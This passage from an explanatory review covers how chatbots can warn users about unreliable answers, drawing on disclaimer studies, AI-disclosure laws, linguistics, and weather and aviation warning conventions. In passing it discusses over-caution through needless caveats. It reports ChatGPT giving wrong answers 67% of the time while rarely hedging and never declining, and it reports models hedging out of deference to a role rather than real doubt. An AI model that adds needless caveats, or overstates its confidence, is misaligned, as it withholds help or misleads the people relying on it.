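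A third group read advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the conclusion themselves. This also made people follow bad advice less. On the bean question they had to do the last step of the arithmetic, and relative to their time on the first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people with plain advice did. Many ignored the advice, and the share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%.

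Sources let readers check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

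| Answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers. Sources moved the two rates in opposite directions, which neither highlighting nor implied answers did.

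Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. Those who did were more accurate, but checking often failed. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may also have been more likely to click, which would explain part of the gap.

Links can also reassure people who don't open them. When Theta gave a wrong answer, adding sources raised the rating of how well it had justified that answer from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale. The study's links led to real pages, most of them accurate, so the pages often contradicted the wrong answers. But a chatbot that takes its mistake from an unreliable web page would link to that page, and a reader who checked it would find the same mistake there.

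Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave readers an unintended warning. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways. But the contradictions seem to have reduced overreliance by about as much as sources did, even though they had no special typeface or position.

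### Disclaimers in current products and laws

Companies have reasons to post a disclaimer whether or not it changes what users do. A disclaimer may limit their liability, although Blanchard and colleagues doubt it does so very well. They cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

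The fall in medical disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues reported is measured from a single model, GPT-3.5, whose disclaimer rate varied widely by subject. It included a disclaimer in 80.7% of answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, so the rate for questions like the antifungal one could hardly fall further.

The researchers also tested models that interpret medical images, and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks like an error. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of mammograms and skin images, and the simple average over the four 2025 models is about 10%. The same calculation reproduces the 2025 figure for written questions, so that figure seems correct.

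Sharma and colleagues reached the models through programming interfaces, so they did not count the notice that appears under the chat window in products such as ChatGPT. The decline they reported was in disclaimers that the models wrote themselves. No comparable count appears to exist for models released after early 2025.

The lost disclaimers may not have been very informative. On images, they were more common when the finding was serious. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 52% of the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34% of mammograms overall. Such disclaimers are useful if they send patients to a doctor, but their frequency followed the severity of the disease, not the chance that the model had misread the image. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is, but only the adaptation would help readers decide where to be careful.

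Lawmakers have mainly required notices that tell people a chatbot is an AI. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025).

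AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* also requires a reminder for users known to be minors at least every three hours during continuing use. The reminder must tell them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier version described in a California State Assembly committee analysis would have required a reminder for all users at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that.

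No experiment appears to have tested reminders at fixed intervals, but other evidence suggests that they would do little to help people catch errors. Telling people that a chatbot is AI had no detectable effect in either experiment that tested it, and most adults already know. The timing of the reminders also doesn't depend on whether an answer is wrong. Suppose a teenager gets 40 replies an hour and 10% of them are wrong. In three hours, the teenager gets 120 replies, 12 of them wrong, and one reminder. The reminder has a 10% chance of following a wrong reply, and at least 11 wrong replies appear without one. Someone who asks a quick question about a medicine will have left long before the reminder is due.

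People should get used to a reminder every three hours more slowly than to a permanent banner, though those who use a chatbot every day would probably still get used to it. The California rule is also meant to interrupt long sessions and to keep children from mistaking a program for a person. A suggestion to take a break gives the user something to do, so it might work even if the sentence about AI doesn't.

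The same law also requires a notice triggered by what the user says. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator's safety protocol must provide for referring them to a crisis service.

### Placement or specificity

Most of the gain seems to come from making a warning specific. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr changed the card's content but not its position, the chatbot's influence halved. People also relied less on Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictions, which were specific but not set apart from the answer. The pop-ups about AI writing were impossible to miss but had no measurable effect. The standing disclaimer that seemed to help with logic questions was also inside the answer, at the end of the advice and in the chatbot's own voice.

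Placement may still matter, but no good experiment has compared the same specific warning inside and outside the prose. The best hint comes from 12 interviews by Smith and colleagues while they were designing their tags. An early version had a panel beside the chat that listed every manipulative tactic used so far. People rarely used the panel and found it overwhelming, but they read the tags directly under the replies. Placing a warning outside the answer was evidently not enough, and warnings probably work best close to the text they concern.

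A warning can also be more specific than a standing disclaimer without identifying individual errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people caught more mistakes in three tasks after reading descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. A chatbot's developer could attach such a description to a whole subject. For example, a notice shown with drug questions could say that the model often leaves out who should not take a medicine.

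Suppose that 20 of 100 answers concern drugs, and that 6 of the 10 wrong answers are among them. If all 20 carry the notice, a marked answer is wrong 30% of the time and an unmarked one 5% of the time. The notice appears on 60% of wrong answers and about 16% of right ones, so the odds that an answer is wrong are nearly four times higher when it carries the notice. Selective hedging in the earlier example multiplied those odds by eight, but it required the model to recognise its own doubtful answers. The subject notice requires only a record of past errors. It would still appear on the correct ibuprofen answer. The reviewers found no study that compared how people treat risky and less risky subjects in the same experiment.

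Marking the one wrong sentence requires a way to find it. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by having their chatbot record which tactic it was about to use before it wrote each reply, so the tags came from its plan. When they tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two people labelling the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs hardly better than chance.

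## Should a model change its register when a question is outside its competence?

A model could also warn about a particular answer by writing the whole answer in a different style, much as the pharmacist slows down when a customer asks about the antifungal. The argument for this comes from linguistics and from institutions that reserve certain words or formats for emergencies. No experiment appears to have tested the idea on chatbot users, so the argument depends on how well those comparisons apply to them.

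### What an unusual form conveys

In pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words, an unusual expression suggests an unusual situation. Laurence Horn described this in 1984 as a division of labour in which speakers use ordinary expressions for ordinary situations and longer or rarer ones, which linguists call marked forms, for unusual ones. Stephen Levinson later made it one of three rules of thumb in his theory of how listeners interpret speech. "Maria stopped the car" suggests that she pressed the brake pedal. "Maria caused the car to stop" describes the same result but suggests something odd, perhaps that she pulled the handbrake from the passenger seat.

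The listener knows that the speaker could have said the shorter "stopped" and assumes there was a reason not to. The most likely reason is that "stopped" would have given the wrong idea, so the listener imagines some other way of stopping a car.

For a chatbot that nearly always writes bulleted answers, a few plain sentences would be the marked form, even though they are shorter. Horn and Levinson wrote about words and phrases, so applying their idea to whole answers is an analogy. The analogy also holds only if readers know the model's usual style and believe that a departure from it has a reason. First-time users don't know that style, and regular users may have trouble keeping up with changes to it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's Instant models between January and May 2026, including a more measured tone in February and fewer bullet-heavy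 answers in May. After an update like that, someone who gets a plain paragraph could reasonably take it for the new default style.

A change of register also gives readers little idea of what is unusual. A suddenly curt answer might mean that the model lacks information, that the question was improper or that the service is overloaded. The model still has to state the problem in words, and a change of register can at most get people to read them.

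### Words and formats reserved for danger

For decades, the US National Weather Service wrote its forecasts entirely in capitals because the teleprinters that carried them had no lower-case letters. By 2016, most of the old equipment had gone and new software allowed mixed case. After its parent agency, NOAA, had tried mixed case at a few offices, the service began switching on 11 May 2016, starting with three routine products and adding severe weather warnings that summer. Forecasters can still use capitals to emphasise threats in extremely dangerous situations. *Weather warnings no longer in all caps* (2016) quotes Art Thomas, the meteorologist in charge of the change, as hoping that capitals would now "get people's attention when it matters". His reasoning applies the theory of marked forms to typography. However, NOAA's announcement, *National Weather Service will stop using all caps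 in its forecasts*, contains no evidence that people respond better to rare capitals.

The service also reserves the phrase "tornado emergency" for storms that could cause rare, catastrophic damage. Forecasters have used it since 1999. According to Wolff (2025), it was informal until 2014, when 46 forecasting offices adopted it as part of a new programme of impact-based warnings. These warnings describe the likely damage as well as the weather, and some carry a tag such as "CONSIDERABLE" or "CATASTROPHIC".

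The evidence for impact-based warnings is mixed. In a series of experiments that includes *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings on Shelter in Place*, people read tornado warnings and rated how likely they were to shut down a manufacturing plant and have its employees take shelter. In earlier rounds, ratings were higher after impact-based warnings than after ordinary ones. But *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* describes a field experiment during threatening weather in which impact-based warnings changed behaviour no more than standard ones did. The people rating tornado warnings had agreed to read every one, while those in the field experiment had other things to do, as chatbot users often do. Impact-based warnings also add information, so even if they clearly worked, that wouldn't show that their dramatic wording was the reason.

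In a well-known aviation accident, listeners took a true statement for routine. A pilot in immediate danger says "Mayday" three times, and controllers give that aircraft precedence over everything else. In January 1990, the crew of Avianca Flight 52 told controllers near New York that they needed "priority" and were running out of fuel, but they never declared an emergency. The plane crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people aboard. Every aircraft approaching its destination is low on fuel to some degree, so the crew's words sounded much like ordinary radio traffic. Since 2012, international rules have included a fixed distress call for dangerously low fuel, "Mayday fuel".

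Airlines also teach junior crew members to challenge a captain in fixed steps, from a question up to a demand. Many American hospitals teach a similar sequence: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable", and "This is a safety issue". The whole team learns the phrases, so everyone knows the last one means stop.

There is some evidence that softer wording fails in these settings. The linguist Charlotte Linde analysed cockpit recordings in the 1980s and found that captains were less likely to take up suggestions that crew members had softened, though people may soften the suggestions they are least sure of. Training in blunt phrases has had mixed results. In a randomised trial that Raemer and colleagues published in 2016, a workshop on speaking up didn't make practising anaesthetists more likely to challenge a colleague in a simulated operation.

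Fear of a superior wouldn't stop a chatbot from using a warning phrase. The difficulty would be that chatbot users haven't been taught what the phrase means and how to respond, as air traffic controllers have with "Mayday". A reserved warning for the public therefore has to come with an explanation each time.

### Three versions of the antifungal answer

Suppose the model has no reliable information about the antifungal and the heart medicine. The hedged answer keeps the usual style:

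> Taking these two medicines together is probably fine at normal doses. The antifungal can slow the breakdown of some other medicines, and common side effects include nausea and headache. Your doctor can adjust the dose if necessary.

The plain answer drops that style and opens with the limitation:

> I don't know whether these two medicines are safe together. Some antifungals cause a dangerous heart rhythm in people who take medicines like yours. Call a pharmacist before your first dose of the antifungal, and don't stop the heart medicine without asking them.

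The boxed answer puts a block that the model never uses for anything else above the usual text:

> NOT VERIFIED: ASK A PHARMACIST FIRST
>
> I have no reliable information about this pair of medicines. Some antifungals cause a dangerous heart rhythm in people who take medicines like yours.
>
> Taking these two medicines together is probably fine at normal doses. (The bullets and the offer follow as before.)

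The table gives predictions, since nobody has tested these versions.

| | Hedged answer | Plain answer | Boxed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will readers notice the warning? | Some will miss one word in a familiar layout | Probably, because there is little else to read | Probably, at least the first few times |
| Will they understand it? | They learn neither the danger nor what to do | They learn what is missing, why it matters and what to do | They learn the same, then read that it is "probably fine" |
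| Is the form rare? | No, "probably" also appears in sound answers | Only if the model seldom writes short answers | Yes, if the developer keeps it so |

Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust an answer more when it has a longer explanation, so the confident bullets could restore much of the trust that the box removed. The model would do better to leave out the guess and keep only the information it has about each medicine separately.

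Brevity alone is a poor sign that a question is outside a model's competence, because chatbots also give short answers to easy questions. OpenAI asks its models to answer "What is the capital of France?" in a single sentence. A reader used to this might take three plain sentences about an antifungal to mean that the question was simple. Opening with "I don't know" prevents this misunderstanding, whatever the layout.

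Much of the plain answer's advantage may come from its content rather than its register. It names the hazard and the next step, which the hedged answer omits. Readers might do just as well if a developer put the same three sentences at the top of the usual bulleted layout. The experiments on notices suggest that specific content matters a great deal, so a model that can't yet change its register could still improve its warnings by making them more specific.

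Hard-to-read fonts do not appear to improve reasoning or memory, so an unfamiliar style may not help simply by slowing readers down. In an experiment published in 2007, Alter and colleagues gave 40 students three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Of the students who read them in a clear font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read them in a hard-to-read font. But in 2015, Meyer and colleagues combined 17 experiments with more than 7,000 participants and found that hard-to-read fonts made no difference to scores. Later researchers also found no reliable memory benefit from Sans Forgetica, a font that an Australian university had designed to be slightly difficult to read.

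These failures are evidence against making a warning awkward or hard to read, but not against making it different from the surrounding text. A box or a plain sentence is easy to read and is supposed to work by attracting attention and conveying that something is wrong.

### Whether models can convey caution through tone

If a model changes its register, the change has to be clear enough for readers to recognise. *ExpressivityBench* (Tint, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models convey a quality without naming it. In one task, the models wrote lines of dialogue in a cautionary, witty, apathetic or apologetic tone. In another, they wrote text messages in a formal or casual register. GPT-4o then guessed which quality each text was meant to convey. The researchers chose it as the grader because its guesses matched human readers' guesses 92% of the time.

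The score shows how much the guesses reveal about the intended quality:

*N* = *I* / *H*,

where *H* is the information needed to identify the quality with certainty and *I* is the information that the guess provides, both in bits. If the guesses are always right, *N* is 1. If they are no better than chance, *N* is 0. Tint and colleagues then divided each model's score by the score for texts written by people, so 1.00 in the table means that the model did as well as people.

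| Model | Tone | Register |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Mistral | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The two columns look similar for the best models, but the human scores behind them were an *N* of 0.94 for tone and only 0.24 for register. If the two registers are equally common and errors are balanced, 0.24 corresponds to guessing right about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So even a model that matches people leaves readers unsure whether a text message is formal or casual, and a slight shift in formality would be a weak warning.

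Results for tone were much better, partly because the task was easy. The researchers had reduced more than 20 tones to four that were as distinct as possible, and few readers would confuse a cautionary remark with a witty one. The antifungal answer also needs something slightly different from a cautionary tone. Someone who calls out "Mind that step" is sure about the step, whereas the model has to convey that its own answer is unreliable. None of the nine tasks tested whether a model can do this.

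The models in this benchmark also had instructions to convey each quality. Without instructions, a model may not become any more tentative on unfamiliar subjects. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Medium, an early model, used phrases such as "not sure" or "perhaps" in 4.0% of its texts on familiar subjects and 3.7% on unfamiliar ones. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia hardly ever used such phrases, and described time machines in the same authoritative tone as real events. These were small models without instruction tuning, so the results don't show how current chatbots behave, but they suggest that learning to predict text doesn't by itself teach a model to change its tone.

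Developers can prompt a model to change its register when it is unsure. One of the prompts that Liu, Yona and colleagues wrote to improve hedging allows the model to include "uh" or "I guess" when these reflect real doubt. Another tells the model that it has just made a serious, overconfident mistake and now feels more cautious. A written "uh" would stand out in an answer about medicines, but it might also seem flippant, and it gives the reader nothing to act on.

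### Keeping the change rare and credible

One objection is that people would get used to the new register too. Even the changing warnings in the app store experiment lost some of their effect, so a special format will probably stay effective only if people rarely see it.

The earlier model gets 1 answer in 100 wrong and gives 10 strong hedges in 1,000 answers, half of them on wrong answers. If it boxes only those 10 answers, someone who asks ten questions a day sees a box about once every ten days. If it boxes all 107 of its hedged answers, the same person sees about one a day. If it boxes every answer about drugs, and drugs make up a fifth of the person's questions as in the subject notice example, a box could appear twice a day.

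Developers would be under pressure to widen the rule, because adding a subject to the list after an embarrassing mistake would look responsible and removing one would look careless. They could resist this by tracking how often the box appears and what share of boxed answers are wrong. Even if the box were rare on average, someone with an uncommon disease might ask mostly questions that the model can't answer reliably, and would see it constantly. They could no longer use the box to choose which answers to check, although its advice to use another source would still be correct.

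Another objection is that a false switch would discredit later ones, perhaps more than a false hedge would, because people are more likely to remember it. In the antifungal example, the reader also has to make a phone call for each boxed answer. If half the boxed answers are wrong, readers make two calls for every mistake they avoid. If 7.5% are wrong, the figure for all of that model's hedges, they make about 13.

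False alarms may do less damage when readers can see the reason for them, as with the near misses in Trainor's tornado survey. A reader who has learned that some antifungals disturb the heart rhythm may think calling the pharmacist was sensible even if the pharmacist approves the combination. A warning box with only a signal word doesn't give that reason.

### Tone in sensitive conversations

A switch to short, plain sentences could feel like a rebuff, especially to someone who is upset. OpenAI has already changed ChatGPT's manner in some sensitive conversations. In 2025, the company began routing messages showing signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, and in October it updated GPT-5 Instant to handle them, according to its release notes. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

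When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI gave subscribers access to GPT-4o again within days and then made GPT-5 warmer. In September, some subscribers complained publicly that OpenAI was moving them from GPT-4o to a colder model without their consent.

These complaints are weak evidence that a change of register does harm. The users had also lost a model they had chosen, and people who didn't mind had no reason to post about it. The complaints do suggest that regular users notice a change of manner quickly, as they must if a register change is to work as a warning. But many of these users concluded that the company was interfering, not that the model was being careful.

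A model could avoid some of this by tying the change in register to a checkable claim and describing the limitation as its own, as in "I don't have reliable information about this pair." A person grieving for a parent usually isn't asking anything with a factual answer, so a rule about unreliable facts wouldn't affect most of that conversation. The hard case is someone in distress who asks about a dose, because they need both a clear warning and a kind tone. The model can provide both only if the register it uses for warnings doesn't have to be cold.

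Developers may still hesitate, because caveats are unpopular and a change of register is meant to interrupt the flow of conversation. People who saw "I'm not sure" in the medical search experiment were less willing to use the tool. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it had updated GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback, reducing unnecessary caveats that interrupt that flow.

### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

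If unreliable answers look different, readers may take an ordinary-looking answer as guaranteed. Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020 research on fake news. When some false headlines carried a warning, people found the unmarked false headlines slightly more believable. The plain answers in the medical search experiment may have gained some trust in the same way.

Some extra trust in ordinary answers is justified. In the example with 10 boxes and 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers, the 990 ordinary answers contain 5 mistakes, so an ordinary answer is wrong about 0.5% of the time instead of 1%. The danger is that people will stop checking ordinary answers altogether. Someone who used to check a random 20% of all answers would have found about 2 of the 10 mistakes, and now finds 5 by checking only the boxed answers. But someone who used to check 80% would have found about 8. A reader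 who stops checking ordinary answers will find fewer mistakes than before if the share of answers they used to check was larger than the share of mistakes that the boxes mark.

Most people probably check far fewer than half of a chatbot's answers, so they would benefit from this box. But a box that marked only 1 mistake in 10 would harm anyone who used to check more than a tenth of answers and now relied on the box instead. Mistakes that the model makes consistently are the most likely to go unmarked. Developers could reduce the danger by stating how many mistakes the box misses, though a permanent notice like this would have the usual weaknesses.

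### Requested styles and other languages

Users can choose a base style for ChatGPT and adjust its warmth and use of emojis. Some also ask for a particular manner, such as one-word answers or the voice of a pirate, and a model that dropped it would be disobeying them. But a switch from a pirate's voice to plain English would be very noticeable, and someone who asked for the voice for fun would probably accept a short interruption about their heart medicine.

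A developer who asks for only valid code may feed the output straight into another program, and an unexpected warning in capitals could break that program. The warning then belongs in a code comment or a separate confidence field that the developer's interface can display. Spoken assistants would need another form of warning, since listeners can't see a box around text.

Tone also differs between languages, and even readers of the same language can disagree about it, as Japanese readers did about doubly hedged answers. A blunt sentence that sounds efficient in English may sound rude in another language, and readers could respond to the rudeness instead of the limitation. This is a good reason to prefer a warning with fixed wording. Translators can translate a sentence such as "I have no reliable information about this pair of medicines", and researchers can test whether readers in each country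 understand it. A general shift in manner would be much harder to translate and test.

### A steady voice or human-like hedging

One rival position is that a model should keep the same voice throughout and state its limits in words. Readers then don't have to interpret changes in tone, and the model can describe its limits as precisely as its knowledge allows. OpenAI's guidance is close to this position. Its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour, covers both uncertainty and tone.

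In the October 2025 version of its guidelines, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. They should do this "naturally, using conversational language", with phrases such as "I think" or "If my sources are correct", and avoid percentages unless someone requests them. The wording should be more explicit when mistakes could cause serious harm. By default, the models should sound like a helpful colleague, but they can adapt their tone to the subject. If much of an answer is uncertain, the model may put a qualifier near the relevant part or at the end. Putting it at the end is risky because people may have learned to skip a chatbot's closing lines.

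The guidance on uncertainty doesn't include a separate format for unreliable answers. Elsewhere in the same version, OpenAI allowed one visible change of register. On hard problems, a model that couldn't reason privately before answering could write something closer to an inner monologue than a polished solution. In August 2026, OpenAI removed outdated guidance for models without private reasoning, probably including this passage, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

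When OpenAI tested models against its whole Model Spec, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These totals don't measure how often a model hedged when it should have.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be open about how confident it is and to know the limits of its expertise. It also lists needless caveats among the signs of excessive caution. Claude may adapt its tone to the setting, but its values and personality should stay the same. This allows a more careful tone on a risky question but doesn't require a reserved one.

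Some methods for improving hedges deliberately make them blend in with the surrounding text. When Liu, Caciularu and colleagues had a model turn confidence scores into words, they instructed it in the final edit to match the target style in tone, register and vocabulary, remove repetitive hedges and smooth the transitions between sentences. People preferred the results for their variety and naturalness. But a warning such as "Mayday" works because its wording doesn't vary. If hedges also lose some of their effect when they resemble the surrounding text, this polishing weakens them in a way that a preference test can't measure.

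Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that models should hedge in a more human way, though not to seem more human for its own sake. They want a model to express doubt consistently, in a way that suits the user, and to explain why it is unsure. They propose research into when a "switch of register" would help, but they use "register" to mean the choice between words and numbers. Their argument still offers some support for the pharmacist's change of manner, because people already know how to interpret such a change.

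But people also hedge for reasons other than doubt. They hedge more when talking to a boss or a teacher, and when the consequences are serious. Listeners allow for this. In one study that Ulmer and colleagues describe, listeners took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. They may have assumed that the speaker was breaking bad news gently. Someone who reads in a chatbot's answer that a dangerous heart rhythm is "possible" could make the same adjustment, even though the model isn't being tactful.

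Models have picked up some of these social habits. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied the imagined situation. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. When they played a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Since the questions were the same, the extra doubt came from the role. The hedges also matched the wrong answers much better in some situations than in others. A model that copies all human hedging will therefore hedge out of deference as well as doubt, and a user who writes like an expert or a superior might get more hedges than a beginner who asks the same question.

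### When no answer is better

The model could also decline to answer, which chatbots have done too rarely in some settings. Ulmer and colleagues recount that when the Columbia Journalism Review asked ChatGPT to identify news articles in March 2025, it was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its answers and never declined.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't settle when to decline, because the model doesn't know in advance whether it is right. That depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. For the antifungal question, suppose the outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −8 and −20 points in that order, and let *p* be the chance that the model is right. On average, a hedged answer is worth

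0.8*p* − 8(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 8/8.8, or 91%. A confident answer is worth *p* − 20(1 − *p*), which beats the hedged one only if *p* is above 98%. The model should therefore decline below 91%, hedge between 91% and 98%, and answer plainly above that. For the release date of a film, a hedged mistake might cost 0.5 points and a confident one 1 point. The model should then decline only below 38%, and could answer plainly above 71%.

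This calculation assumes that readers notice every hedge. If they notice only half, and treat the rest as confident answers, a hedged right answer is worth 0.9 points on average and a hedged wrong one −14. The threshold for declining the antifungal question then rises from 91% to 94%. At 93%, the model should answer with a hedge if readers always notice it, but decline if they notice it only half the time. The scores are invented, but the threshold rises whenever a noticed hedge reduces the harm of a mistake by a larger percentage (here 60%) than it reduces the value of a right answer (here 20%).

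Declining to answer has drawbacks that the zero doesn't reflect. The reader may turn to a worse source, or rephrase the question until the model answers. OpenAI's own examples take this into account. Its models shouldn't respond to a difficult mathematics problem with "This question is too hard for me", but when someone requests a calculation that the model can't do reliably, it may say that it isn't sure and name a tool that can do it. Similarly, the plain antifungal answer doesn't say whether the combination is safe, but it explains the danger and refers the reader to a pharmacist.
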